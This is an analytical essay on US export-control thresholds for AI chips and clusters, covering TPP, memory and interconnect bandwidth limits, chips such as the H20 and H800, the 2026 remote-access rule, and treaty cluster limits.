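The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, and amount of memory in the package are no higher than the licence application states. The applicant must also state the chip's peak power consumption and explain any changes to the model's specifications since its launch. This information could alert BIS to a fast chip that the manufacturer has slowed down in firmware for export.

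BIS does not prescribe a test method, and TPP is difficult to test directly because it is a theoretical peak, while a laboratory can measure only the speed a chip achieves. Suppose an exporter declares a TPP of 20,000 for a chip whose true peak is 24,000. If the test program reaches 80% of the peak, the laboratory will measure 19,200 and may wrongly approve the chip. To catch the error, the laboratory would also have to check the number of active units and the maximum clock speed, or compare the result with that of a chip whose peak it already knows. It should also fill the test matrices with nonzero numbers, so that the chip can't raise the result by skipping multiplications by zero.

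The laboratory does not have to test every chip. It can choose a representative sample from each batch, which prevents the exporter from handing over only slow ones, but BIS sets no minimum sample size. If a share p of a large shipment is faster than declared and the laboratory tests n chips at random, its chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one chip in ten is too fast, 29 tests give a 95% chance of finding one. If one in a hundred is too fast, the laboratory needs 299 tests for the same chance, and a sample of 30 would miss the fast chips about three times out of four. A small sample is enough to detect a false specification that applies to the whole model, since every chip would show it. It offers much less protection against an exporter who mixes a few faster chips into a large shipment.

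## What a speed threshold leaves out

TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, but chips also have to fetch numbers from memory and exchange results with other chips. A chip with a low TPP can therefore do some jobs as well as one whose TPP is several times higher. Since 2022, the US government has tried four additional tests to account for this, and Nvidia designed new chips for China to avoid being restricted by the first two.

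### Why a slow chip can keep up

Engineers often estimate a chip's real speed with the roofline model:

achieved speed = the lesser of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a job requires for each byte the chip reads from memory. As it increases, the achieved speed rises until memory no longer limits the chip, then levels off at the chip's peak speed.

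The H20 has a peak of 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. But the H20 has faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with 3,350. The H20 reaches its peak on jobs that do at least 37 operations for each byte moved to or from memory, while the H100 needs about 295.

Generating text for one user requires few operations per byte read from memory. Suppose a model has 30 billion 16-bit weights, or 60 gigabytes in total. For every token, the chip reads each two-byte weight once and uses it in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, so it performs one operation per byte. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the H20 to 4 trillion operations per second and the H100 to 3.35 trillion, or about 67 and 56 tokens per second. At that rate, the H100 runs at less than 1% of its peak speed.

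An operator can improve this by serving several users at once, because the chip then reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. With 16-bit weights, the number of operations per byte equals the number of users:

| Users served at once | H20 (trillion operations per second) | H100 (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.35 |
| 16 | 64 | 54 |
| 37 | 148 | 124 |
| 44 | 148 | 147 |
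| 128 | 148 | 429 |
| 295 or more | 148 | about 989 |

The H20 is faster with up to 44 users, although its TPP is 15% of the H100's. Beyond that, the H100 is faster by a growing margin. Long conversations help the H20, because each chip must also read a separate record of the preceding text for every user, and that reading can't be shared across users. In training and in reading long prompts, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so both chips can approach their peak speeds and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast.

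In a 2025 analysis of H20 exports, the Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The roofline gives the same figure for small groups of users, but that figure is too high for inference in general, because a busy online service can often group more than 44 requests and has to read prompts as well as answer them.

IFP makes a stronger case that inference now matters for building models as well as for running them. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and reinforcement learning requires a model to produce large numbers of answers. A chip that is poor at ordinary training can do much of this work.

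### The 2022 limit on links between chips

BIS already considered more than arithmetic speed in its first AI chip rule. Developers divide the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results at every step, so fast chips with slow links may spend much of their time waiting for data.

That is why the 2022 rule covered only chips whose links carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, this figure combined traffic in both directions across all the chip's inputs and outputs, except traffic with ordinary working memory. Chips "programmable to have" this rate also met the test, so a manufacturer could not avoid the rule with a software setting that buyers could change.

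The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed either one. Nvidia kept its chips' full arithmetic speed but slowed their links to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. It sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

Intel seems to have done the same with its Gaudi2 accelerator. Intel (2023) lists a version with 24 links of 100 gigabits per second, which total 600 gigabytes per second in both directions combined. Another Intel datasheet, which includes a web link to BIS's page for public comments on the rule, lists a version with 21 links. These carry 525 gigabytes per second, and the connection to the host computer adds about 64, for a total of 589. A 22nd link would have raised the total to about 614, so Intel apparently removed only as many links as it had to.

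The H800's slower links reduced training speed by less than the difference in bandwidth, because a chip can calculate and communicate at the same time. Suppose that in each training step a chip calculates for 50 milliseconds and exchanges 10 gigabytes of data. The exchange takes 11 milliseconds on an H100 and 25 on an H800. If the software overlaps the two tasks fully, both chips finish the step in 50 milliseconds. The H800 falls behind only when its exchange takes longer than the calculation. If the calculation took 15 milliseconds, for example, the step would take 25 milliseconds on the H800 and 15 on the H100.

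DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. According to IFP, Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and had to stop exporting it that October.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains the change by saying that some uncontrolled chips could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The revised entry has no transfer-rate test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences because of their TPP alone. But BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the test.

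BIS also asked for comments on using a link limit to exempt products that would otherwise need a licence. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely with each other, but their traffic with the outside world would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. At that rate, sending the 60 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take a minute. Customers could run models and train small ones but could not easily join many of these products into one large training system.

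### Performance density

The 2023 revision also dealt with buyers who get around the TPP threshold by combining smaller chips. A chip with a quarter of an H100's performance, for instance, would have a TPP of 3,956, below the threshold of 4,800.

To prevent this, BIS added a test of how much performance a manufacturer fits into each square millimetre of silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

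The applicable die area includes every logic die in the chip made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories use. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the area and the same density. For data-centre chips, BIS set these tiers:

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment in 2023 for exports to China |
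|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

In the notice tiers, an exporter could ship without a licence if BIS did not object within 25 days. The density limit of 5.92 is slightly below the A100's 6.04, which also suggests that BIS used that chip as its reference.

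This makes smaller chips a more expensive substitute. A buyer who wants a combined TPP of a million needs about 51,000 square millimetres of silicon at the H100's density, but more than 312,000 if each chip's density has to stay below 3.2. The test doesn't apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A chip with a tenth of an H100's performance would have a TPP of 1,582, so the test wouldn't cover it, but the buyer would have to pay for ten times as many packages and connect them.

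Die area is a poor basis for regulation, because a designer can increase it without making the chip faster. For example, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 5.75, which puts it in a notice tier. Adding 320 square millimetres of silicon lowers the density to 3.19, and the rule no longer covers the chip. The extra silicon could be a cheap die from an older factory, as long as its transistors are non-planar. It would raise the cost of the chip, but perhaps by less than the designer would earn from selling it in China.

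The H20 shows how much a large area can help. Because it shares the H100's 814-square-millimetre design, its disabled circuits add nothing to its score but still count as area, and its density is only 2.9. If Nvidia had designed a new chip with the H20's speed and the H100's density, it would have measured about 122 square millimetres and needed a licence. (A real design would be larger, since the memory connections also take up space.)

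The test can also penalise better manufacturing. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 700 square millimetres has a density of 2.9 and isn't covered. If its maker uses a newer process to shrink the design to 330 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.1 and the chip needs a licence, although it runs no faster. BIS anticipated this problem for consumer products and exempted them from the lower limits so that the rule would not cover more and more of them over time.

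### The H20 and the bandwidth limits of 2025

Nvidia built the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 at which a notice tier starts, and its density is below 3.2, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS. The rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia restored them to full speed.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
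|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |

By April 2025, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s, which IFP estimates at 1.3 million chips. IFP proposed two ways to cover them. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with the kind of high-bandwidth memory that already needed a licence when sold separately. This would reuse existing definitions, but it would treat fast and slow processors alike. Alternatively, BIS could add memory bandwidth to its tests for chips, with a limit it could easily adjust.

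The government had already chosen something close to the second option. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025), the government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

More precise limits became public through Intel, which told Chinese customers about them. As investingLive summarises the reports, a chip needed a licence if it met any of three conditions:

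- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 or more
- a total of 1,700 or more for the two together

The H20 far exceeds the limits for memory bandwidth and for the total. The reports say that it far exceeds all these limits, but its links and host connection together carry about 1,030 gigabytes per second, which is below the limit for input and output. Nvidia's account also differs from Intel's, since a chip with 2,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth would need a licence under Intel's figures but wouldn't match the H20's memory bandwidth.

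The 2022 link test was an extra condition that a chip had to meet before the rule applied, so it narrowed the rule. Under the 2025 tests, high bandwidth was enough by itself, however slow the chip's arithmetic. This covered chips like the H20, which earlier rules had missed, but it could also cover chips that have little to do with AI. A modern network switch chip, for instance, moves thousands of gigabytes per second and does hardly any arithmetic. A general rule with these limits would have to exclude such products.

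The combined limit is also rather arbitrary, because memory bandwidth and links serve different purposes. A chip with 1,300 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 300 of input and output bandwidth has the same total as one with 600 and 1,000. The first would generate text more than twice as fast for a single user, if the model fits in its memory.

Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and TrendForce cites a Bloomberg estimate that the company could lose $14–18 billion in annual revenue. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China* reports that Nvidia was planning another version with much less memory. The limits don't cover memory capacity, but removing memory stacks from a chip also reduces its memory bandwidth. An H20 with a third of its memory would have a bandwidth of about 1,330 gigabytes per second, just below the first limit. Nvidia would still have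 had to slow the chip's links by more than half to meet the combined limit. The company's RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card for China released that August, has a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second and no fast links to other chips.

### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026, BIS used memory bandwidth for a different purpose, to decide which powerful chips it might allow into China. Besides the TPP limit of 21,000 for case-by-case review, the rule in the Federal Register sets a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth". (DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers and AI chips.)

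BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and 4,800 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The MI325X has 6,000 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. BIS doesn't explain how it chose the limits, but it seems to have set them so that AMD's chip would qualify.

Under the definition of memory bandwidth, a designer can't hide bandwidth by moving the memory. The definition covers memory inside the chip's package and elsewhere on the circuit board. If a chip reaches some of its memory over its links to other devices, the manufacturer can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but must count it in one figure or the other.

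The memory bandwidth limit doesn't count SRAM, the very fast memory built into the processor. Some inference chips keep a model's weights there and hardly use DRAM. Such a chip could generate text faster than an H200 even though its DRAM bandwidth is almost zero. Each chip would hold only a small part of a large model, so the buyer would need many. BIS also sets no limit on a chip's interconnect bandwidth or the amount of DRAM in its package.

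Instead, BIS limits quantity. The total TPP of a product exported to China can't exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. This rules out another chip like the H800 or H20, because a product that Nvidia sells only in China has no American sales and therefore a limit of zero. But the limit applies to each product separately and counts American sales since the product's launch, so it can be high for an established chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

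Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, also cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. This is a reasonable figure for training, since the ratio of the chips' TPPs is 6.7. But when memory limits the speed, the H200 is only 1.2 times as fast. The new policy therefore adds much more to China's capacity for training models than to its capacity for generating text.

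### One number or several

The case for a single number is that people can apply it correctly. An unnamed commenter on the 2022 rule argued that complicated controls lead to misunderstandings and violations, so simpler ones serve BIS's aims better. BIS uses a single number in its November 2026 rule on remote access. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold of 12 million counts only TPP. A data centre can therefore give Chinese companies remote access to 758 H100s or 758 H200s, even though the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth.

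When BIS answered comments in 2023, it conceded that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones, but said it preferred them because they restrict sensitive trade without blocking civilian trade. IFP wants the controls to test memory bandwidth too, because tests of speed and density alone did not restrict the H20.

A more basic problem, according to Tang and Tran, is that the government hasn't settled what the controls are for. It might want to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth, or only influence how it develops. The right tests depend on the aim. If the aim is to limit the training of large models, TPP alone works fairly well, because training depends mostly on arithmetic. The H20 was a weak chip for that purpose, and its TPP was correspondingly low. If the aim includes limiting the running of models at scale, or training that relies on generating large amounts of text,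 TPP alone will miss some of the most useful chips.

In that case, the best rule would set separate limits for TPP and memory bandwidth, the two hardware figures in the roofline formula, and require a licence for a chip that exceeds either. Both figures are on the datasheet, so the second limit would add little work for exporters. It would also stop designers from offsetting a cut in one figure by raising the other without limit. A limit on performance density is harder to justify, because density describes how a factory made the chip, and two chips with very different densities can be equally useful to the buyer. A limit on the total TPP that each buyer receives would deal more directly with purchases of many small chips, if BIS could track the sales.

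## Thresholds for clusters and data centres

Buyers can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, and the obvious response is to limit the chips' combined performance. The owner scores a cluster by adding up the peak speeds of its chips. A thousand H100s, each with a dense speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, total 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This sum overstates the cluster's real performance, but anyone with a list of the chips and their datasheets can check it.

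A data centre's total TPP is the sum of each chip's score in its own best format, even if the other chips don't support that format. For example, a data centre with 379 H100s and 111 B300s has a total of just under 12 million. Half of that comes from the B300s' speed in FP4, which the H100s don't support. If all the chips ran in FP8, the total would be 10 million.

Deciding which chips belong to the same cluster is harder. A law can define a cluster as the machines in one building, on one fast network, within a set volume of space, or under one owner. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule used ownership in a clause, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that limited what share of its AI computing power an approved company could place outside certain countries. The total included every chip above the threshold that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Moving chips between buildings does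 not change this total, but a company can lower it by renting chips instead of buying them, or by holding them through firms that appear unrelated.

### The 10^20 reporting line

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster to report its location and total computing power to the government. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The machines also had to be in a single data centre and "transitively connected" by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. "Transitively" means that the connection can run through other machines, so A and C are connected if both have fast links to B.

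In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation to put the order into effect. It kept the 10^20 figure but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data centre. It also added the words "without sparsity", so only dense speeds would count. BIS never finalised the proposal, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Because the definition doesn't require the chips to be in one building, a company can't avoid the threshold by putting half of them across the street. But the higher network speed in the definition made it easier to avoid the threshold by splitting training between sites joined by a slower link. Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange a 16-bit update for each one, or 1,600 gigabits in total. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, the exchange takes 16 seconds. Doing this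 after every ten-second training step would more than double the training time. If each site instead works alone for 100 steps between exchanges, the exchanges take up less than 2% of the time, although the model may learn somewhat less from each step. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list such low-bandwidth training among the trends that make a compute threshold harder to maintain.

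### How many chips reach the line

Neither the order nor the BIS proposal specified a number format. The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 OP/s at Nvidia's ratings, to the nearest hundred. The last row shows roughly how many it takes to reach 12 million TPP, the limit in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

| Rating | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, dense | 101,100 | 44,400 | 44,400 |
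| FP16, sparse | 50,500 | 22,200 | 22,200 |
| FP8, dense | 50,500 | 22,200 | 22,200 |
| FP8, sparse | 25,300 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| FP4, dense | no FP4 | 11,100 | 7,400 |
| FP4, sparse | no FP4 | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| **12 million TPP** | **758** | **333** | **222** |

The first cluster of 100,000 H100s, at xAI's site in Memphis, had a combined speed of 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s at FP16, about 1% below the order's reporting threshold. Its speed at FP8 was almost double the threshold. Because the order did not specify a number format, whether the company had to report the cluster would have depended on which format was used.

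The phrase "for training AI" suggests counting only the formats that people train in. In 2023, those were 16-bit formats and perhaps FP8. Nvidia has since trained a 550-billion-parameter model largely in FP4, so the phrase could now reasonably include FP4. The number of B300s needed to reach the threshold would then fall from 22,200 to 7,400 without anyone amending the text.

BIS counts speed "without sparsity", which halves the figure for most ratings. For the B300 at FP4, it reduces the figure by only a quarter, because Nvidia rates that chip at 18,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 13,500 trillion without.

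The TPP row needs only one number per chip, because the formula determines the format and excludes sparsity. Rounding can still change the limit by one chip. At the 16-bit score of 15,824, a data centre could have 758 H100s without passing 12 million. But the slightly higher 8-bit score of 15,832 is the one that legally counts, and 758 chips at that score total 12,000,656, so the limit is strictly 757.

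### The supercomputer definition

An older rule in the US export regulations defines a "supercomputer" as a system with a theoretical maximum performance of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

The definition matters because it can block the sale of chips that are otherwise free to export. As IFP explains, the restriction covers chips that perform as few as 8 trillion operations per second if the exporter knows they are going into a supercomputer in China or another embargoed country. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that they are. Whether such a sale is restricted therefore depends almost entirely on the cluster threshold rather than the chip threshold.

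In April 2025, IFP used this definition to argue that Nvidia's pending H20 sales to China were probably illegal. An H20 performs 74 trillion operations per second in the TF32 format, so about 2,700 of them reach the 200-petaflop threshold. The buyers would have had to spread the 1.3 million chips on order over almost 500 clusters to avoid using any of them in a supercomputer. IFP thought this very unlikely, since companies normally build large clusters when they can.

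IFP also suspected that one of the buyers, Tencent, already had a supercomputer. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, and training the model reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. IFP calculated that this would have taken 2,700 H20s four to nine months, and thought it more likely that Tencent had used a larger cluster. The four-month figure assumes 90% utilisation, which is unrealistic. At 60%, the run would have taken between five and six months. The evidence is suggestive but not proof, because Tencent did not say how long the training took, and the instructions that mention H20s concern only fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training.

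The count of 2,700 depends on treating TF32 as a 32-bit format, although the chip multiplies using only 19 bits. In ordinary FP32, which is what "single-precision" usually means, IFP lists the H20 at 44 trillion operations per second, so a cluster would reach the threshold at about 4,500 chips. The buyers would still have needed almost 300 separate clusters, so IFP's main argument still holds.

IFP also considers the 2,048 H800s behind DeepSeek's V3 model a likely breach, but this claim is weaker because it depends on the number format. The chips perform about 1,010 petaflops in TF32, five times the limit, but only 137 petaflops in FP32, at about 67 trillion operations per second each, which is below the limit.

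IFP's volume estimate has a similar weakness. It puts 2,703 H20s in 338 servers and 85 racks, arranges the racks in two rows with aisles, and arrives at 15,295 cubic feet, well within the limit of 41,600. But this counts only the space up to the top of the racks, at seven feet. With a 20-foot ceiling, the same floor encloses 43,700 cubic feet, which is over the limit. IFP acknowledges that BIS doesn't say how much floor space to include, or whether cooling equipment counts. A builder could exploit this ambiguity by spacing out the racks to exceed the limit, but would need a bigger building and longer cables.

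In April 2025, the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20. IFP's editor's note treats this as confirmation that the exports violated the supercomputer rule. According to Nvidia, the requirement addressed the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, which is a weaker claim.

The definition has become less useful because designers have stopped improving chips' performance in the number formats it uses. Reaching 100 petaflops at 64 bits takes about 2,700 B200s but more than 83,000 B300s, even though the B300 is the better AI chip.

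### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent thousands of them in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed that position in 2014.

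The November 2026 rule narrows this exemption. A supplier now needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will give companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts to show users. It uses "super intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order changed the government's terminology, so an "SI chip" is an AI chip.

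*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

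Twelve million is a low limit by the standards of large AI developers. It corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at 16 bits, less than 1/130 of the executive order's threshold. Three of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 racks together exceed it. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have totalled 32.4 million, so a customer at the limit would have needed about 2.7 times as long to train V3. DeepSeek reported a run of less than two months, so the same run at the limit would have taken up to five and a half months.

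The limit applies to speed, regardless of how long a customer keeps the chips. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year stays below it, while one that rents 7,500 for a month is far above it, even though it gets less total computation.

The limit's effect also depends on whether customers' shares are added together. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to access for "companies" from the restricted countries, while Wiley's alert refers to access for "an entity". Ten Chinese tenants with 700 H100s each would individually be under the limit, at about 11 million TPP, but would have 111 million between them. Only adding the shares together prevents a company from avoiding the limit by dividing its order among affiliates, but it also means that one tenant's growth can put the data centre over the limit for all of them.

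BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster defines these as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition depends on what the network is for and, unlike the executive order, sets no minimum speed. Counting linked sites together makes splitting a training run across them a much less useful way to evade the threshold. But cloud companies routinely copy data and shift work between sites for ordinary reasons, such as surviving a power cut, so a company with 100 H100s for Chinese customers in each of 20 cities could have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 31.6 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider putting customers from the restricted countries on separate equipment.

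It also singles out the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for comment, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also criticises some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier remote access as "contestable". Companies have a good argument that they relied on the government's opinions of 2009 and 2014.

The rule can apply long after the original sale. If a data centre that served only European customers takes on Chinese ones and passes the limit, its operator needs a licence even if it bought the chips from someone else. Operators that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

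Sellers have reacted as if the threshold were zero. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that sellers refuse to supply these specialised cloud companies if any capacity goes to Chinese customers. This is understandable, since a seller can't easily check how many chips a tenant is using, but it means the threshold's exact value has little effect for now. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

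They also point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The new requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that stay in the United States.

### Treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements on AI set cluster thresholds that differ by a factor of more than 6,000. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include such a threshold: Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. All three also set thresholds for the total computation in a training run. The last column below shows how long a cluster at its threshold would take to reach the same proposal's training threshold, at FP16 and 40% utilisation.

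| Proposal | Above the threshold | Cluster threshold | H100s at FP16 | Training threshold (FLOP) | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | ban | 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,100 | 10^27 | 289 days |
| Miotti | ban | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,110 | 10^27 | 7.9 years |
| Aguirre | licence | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,011 | 10^25 | 289 days |
| Miotti | licence | 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 10^25 | 7.9 years |
| Scher | monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 10^22 | 18 days |

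Under Miotti's limits, a legal cluster would take eight years to reach the training threshold. No developer would wait that long, so the cluster threshold is the effective limit. Under Aguirre's, a developer with a legal cluster could reach the training threshold in under ten months, so inspectors would have to check total training compute as well as cluster size. Under Scher's draft, 16 unmonitored H100s could pass the level above which training must be monitored in less than three weeks, but they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which the draft prohibits outright.

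Like the executive order's threshold, a threshold in plain FLOP/s doesn't specify numerical precision. A single server with eight B300s performs 1.8 × 10^16 operations per second at FP16, far below Miotti's licensing threshold of 10^17. At FP4, the same server performs 1.08 × 10^17 and would need a licence.

Scher's draft expresses its threshold in H100s, which is easier to picture but requires a way to convert other chips into H100s. Sixteen H100s equal about 7 B300s by FP16 speed, 4.7 by TPP, which the draft uses, and 2.3 if each chip counts at its fastest format without weighting. An eight-chip B300 server is over the threshold on every measure, but the choice of measure would matter for smaller machines and for a treaty with a higher threshold.

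Clusters with equal arithmetic performance can also differ greatly in other work. At FP16, 107 H20s match 16 H100s. When memory bandwidth limits the speed, as it does in generating text for a few users, those 107 chips can do the work of about 128 H100s.

A cluster threshold misses the computing power of any chips it does not count. In *Part III* of a series on building treaty controls into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that a country could stockpile legal chips without such controls and assemble them into powerful clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis, although they expect low-bandwidth training to make such hardware more useful. Including every gaming card would bring millions of private owners under the treaty.

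### From a training run to a cluster limit

A more principled way to choose the number is to start from a training run that the law should prevent, and from the time within which it should be impossible. The formula for training time then gives the largest cluster that the law can allow. If developers can combine several sites, the limit for each one is:

limit per site = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × utilisation × effective number of sites)

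The effective number of sites is the actual number multiplied by the share of their speed they keep when working together over long distances. Five sites that keep 80% of their speed count as four.

The earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation on one site, gave a limit of about 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s. A cautious drafter would assume that developers can do more to stay under the limit. If they achieve 60% utilisation, combine five sites at 80% efficiency and train for a year, the limit for the same run falls by a factor of 22, to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s per site, or about 1,340 H100s at FP16.

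The formula can also show how much an existing threshold restricts training. The US limit of 12 million TPP corresponds to 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second at FP8. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size needs 193 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's training threshold, so the US limit delays such a run by months but does not prevent it.

If a developer could use five such clusters without BIS treating them as linked, again at 80% efficiency, the time would fall to 48 days. The definition of linked data centres therefore matters as much as the figure of 12 million. A rule applied to each building separately would be about four times weaker against this developer, and weaker still against one with more sites.

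Counting sites together does not stop a developer from training for longer, however. A run of 386 days instead of 193 allows twice as many operations at the same legal speed. Delaying the run also helps the developer. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, a developer who starts nine months later can train an equally capable model in 96 days on the same cluster.

### Finding small clusters

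Lower limits are stricter but harder to enforce, because smaller data centres are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In a test they cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

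A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or hotel's. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and uses about as much electricity as a medium-sized business, of which there are millions.

Aguirre's ban at 10^20 FLOP/s would apply to sites that satellites can find, unless their owners deliberately hide them. Miotti's ban at 10^19 is at the edge of what satellites can detect, and the cautious limit of 1.3 × 10^18 is well below it. Newer chips make sites at any given FLOP/s threshold harder to find, because the same speed fits in a smaller building.

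Sales records can help. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to specific companies, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. They guess that about a million chips remain unaccounted for, enough for several clusters above the threshold of Aguirre's ban. Company records may also be wrong about where the chips are now. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s at one kilowatt each.

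For limits of about 1,000 chips or fewer, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible at any threshold, because so few companies make advanced AI chips and their memory. Tracking would work best for chips made after an agreement begins. Inspectors would still have to find the chips already in circulation, which are enough to fill thousands of sites of that size.

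## How earlier computer thresholds kept up with hardware

The United States has controlled computer exports by speed since the 1980s, long before AI chips. Since then it has tried several measures of speed and raised its limits at least ten times to keep up with improving hardware.

*Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, describes how these controls began without a published threshold. Under a 1984 agreement, the United States and Japan worked from a list of the ten or so fastest computers, and American officials controlled new machines that exceeded 100 million FLOP/s. Manufacturers complained that the decisions seemed arbitrary. In 1991, the two governments replaced the list with a limit on a score called composite theoretical performance (CTP).

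### Composite theoretical performance

The unit of CTP is a million theoretical operations per second, or Mtops. The full method appears in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the agency that later became BIS. For each arithmetic unit, the exporter first finds an effective rate R, in millions of operations per second. With floating-point numbers, R is the rate of additions or multiplications, whichever is higher. With whole numbers, it is a third of the rate of additions. The exporter then adjusts R for the length of the numbers:

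score = R × (1/3 + bits/96)

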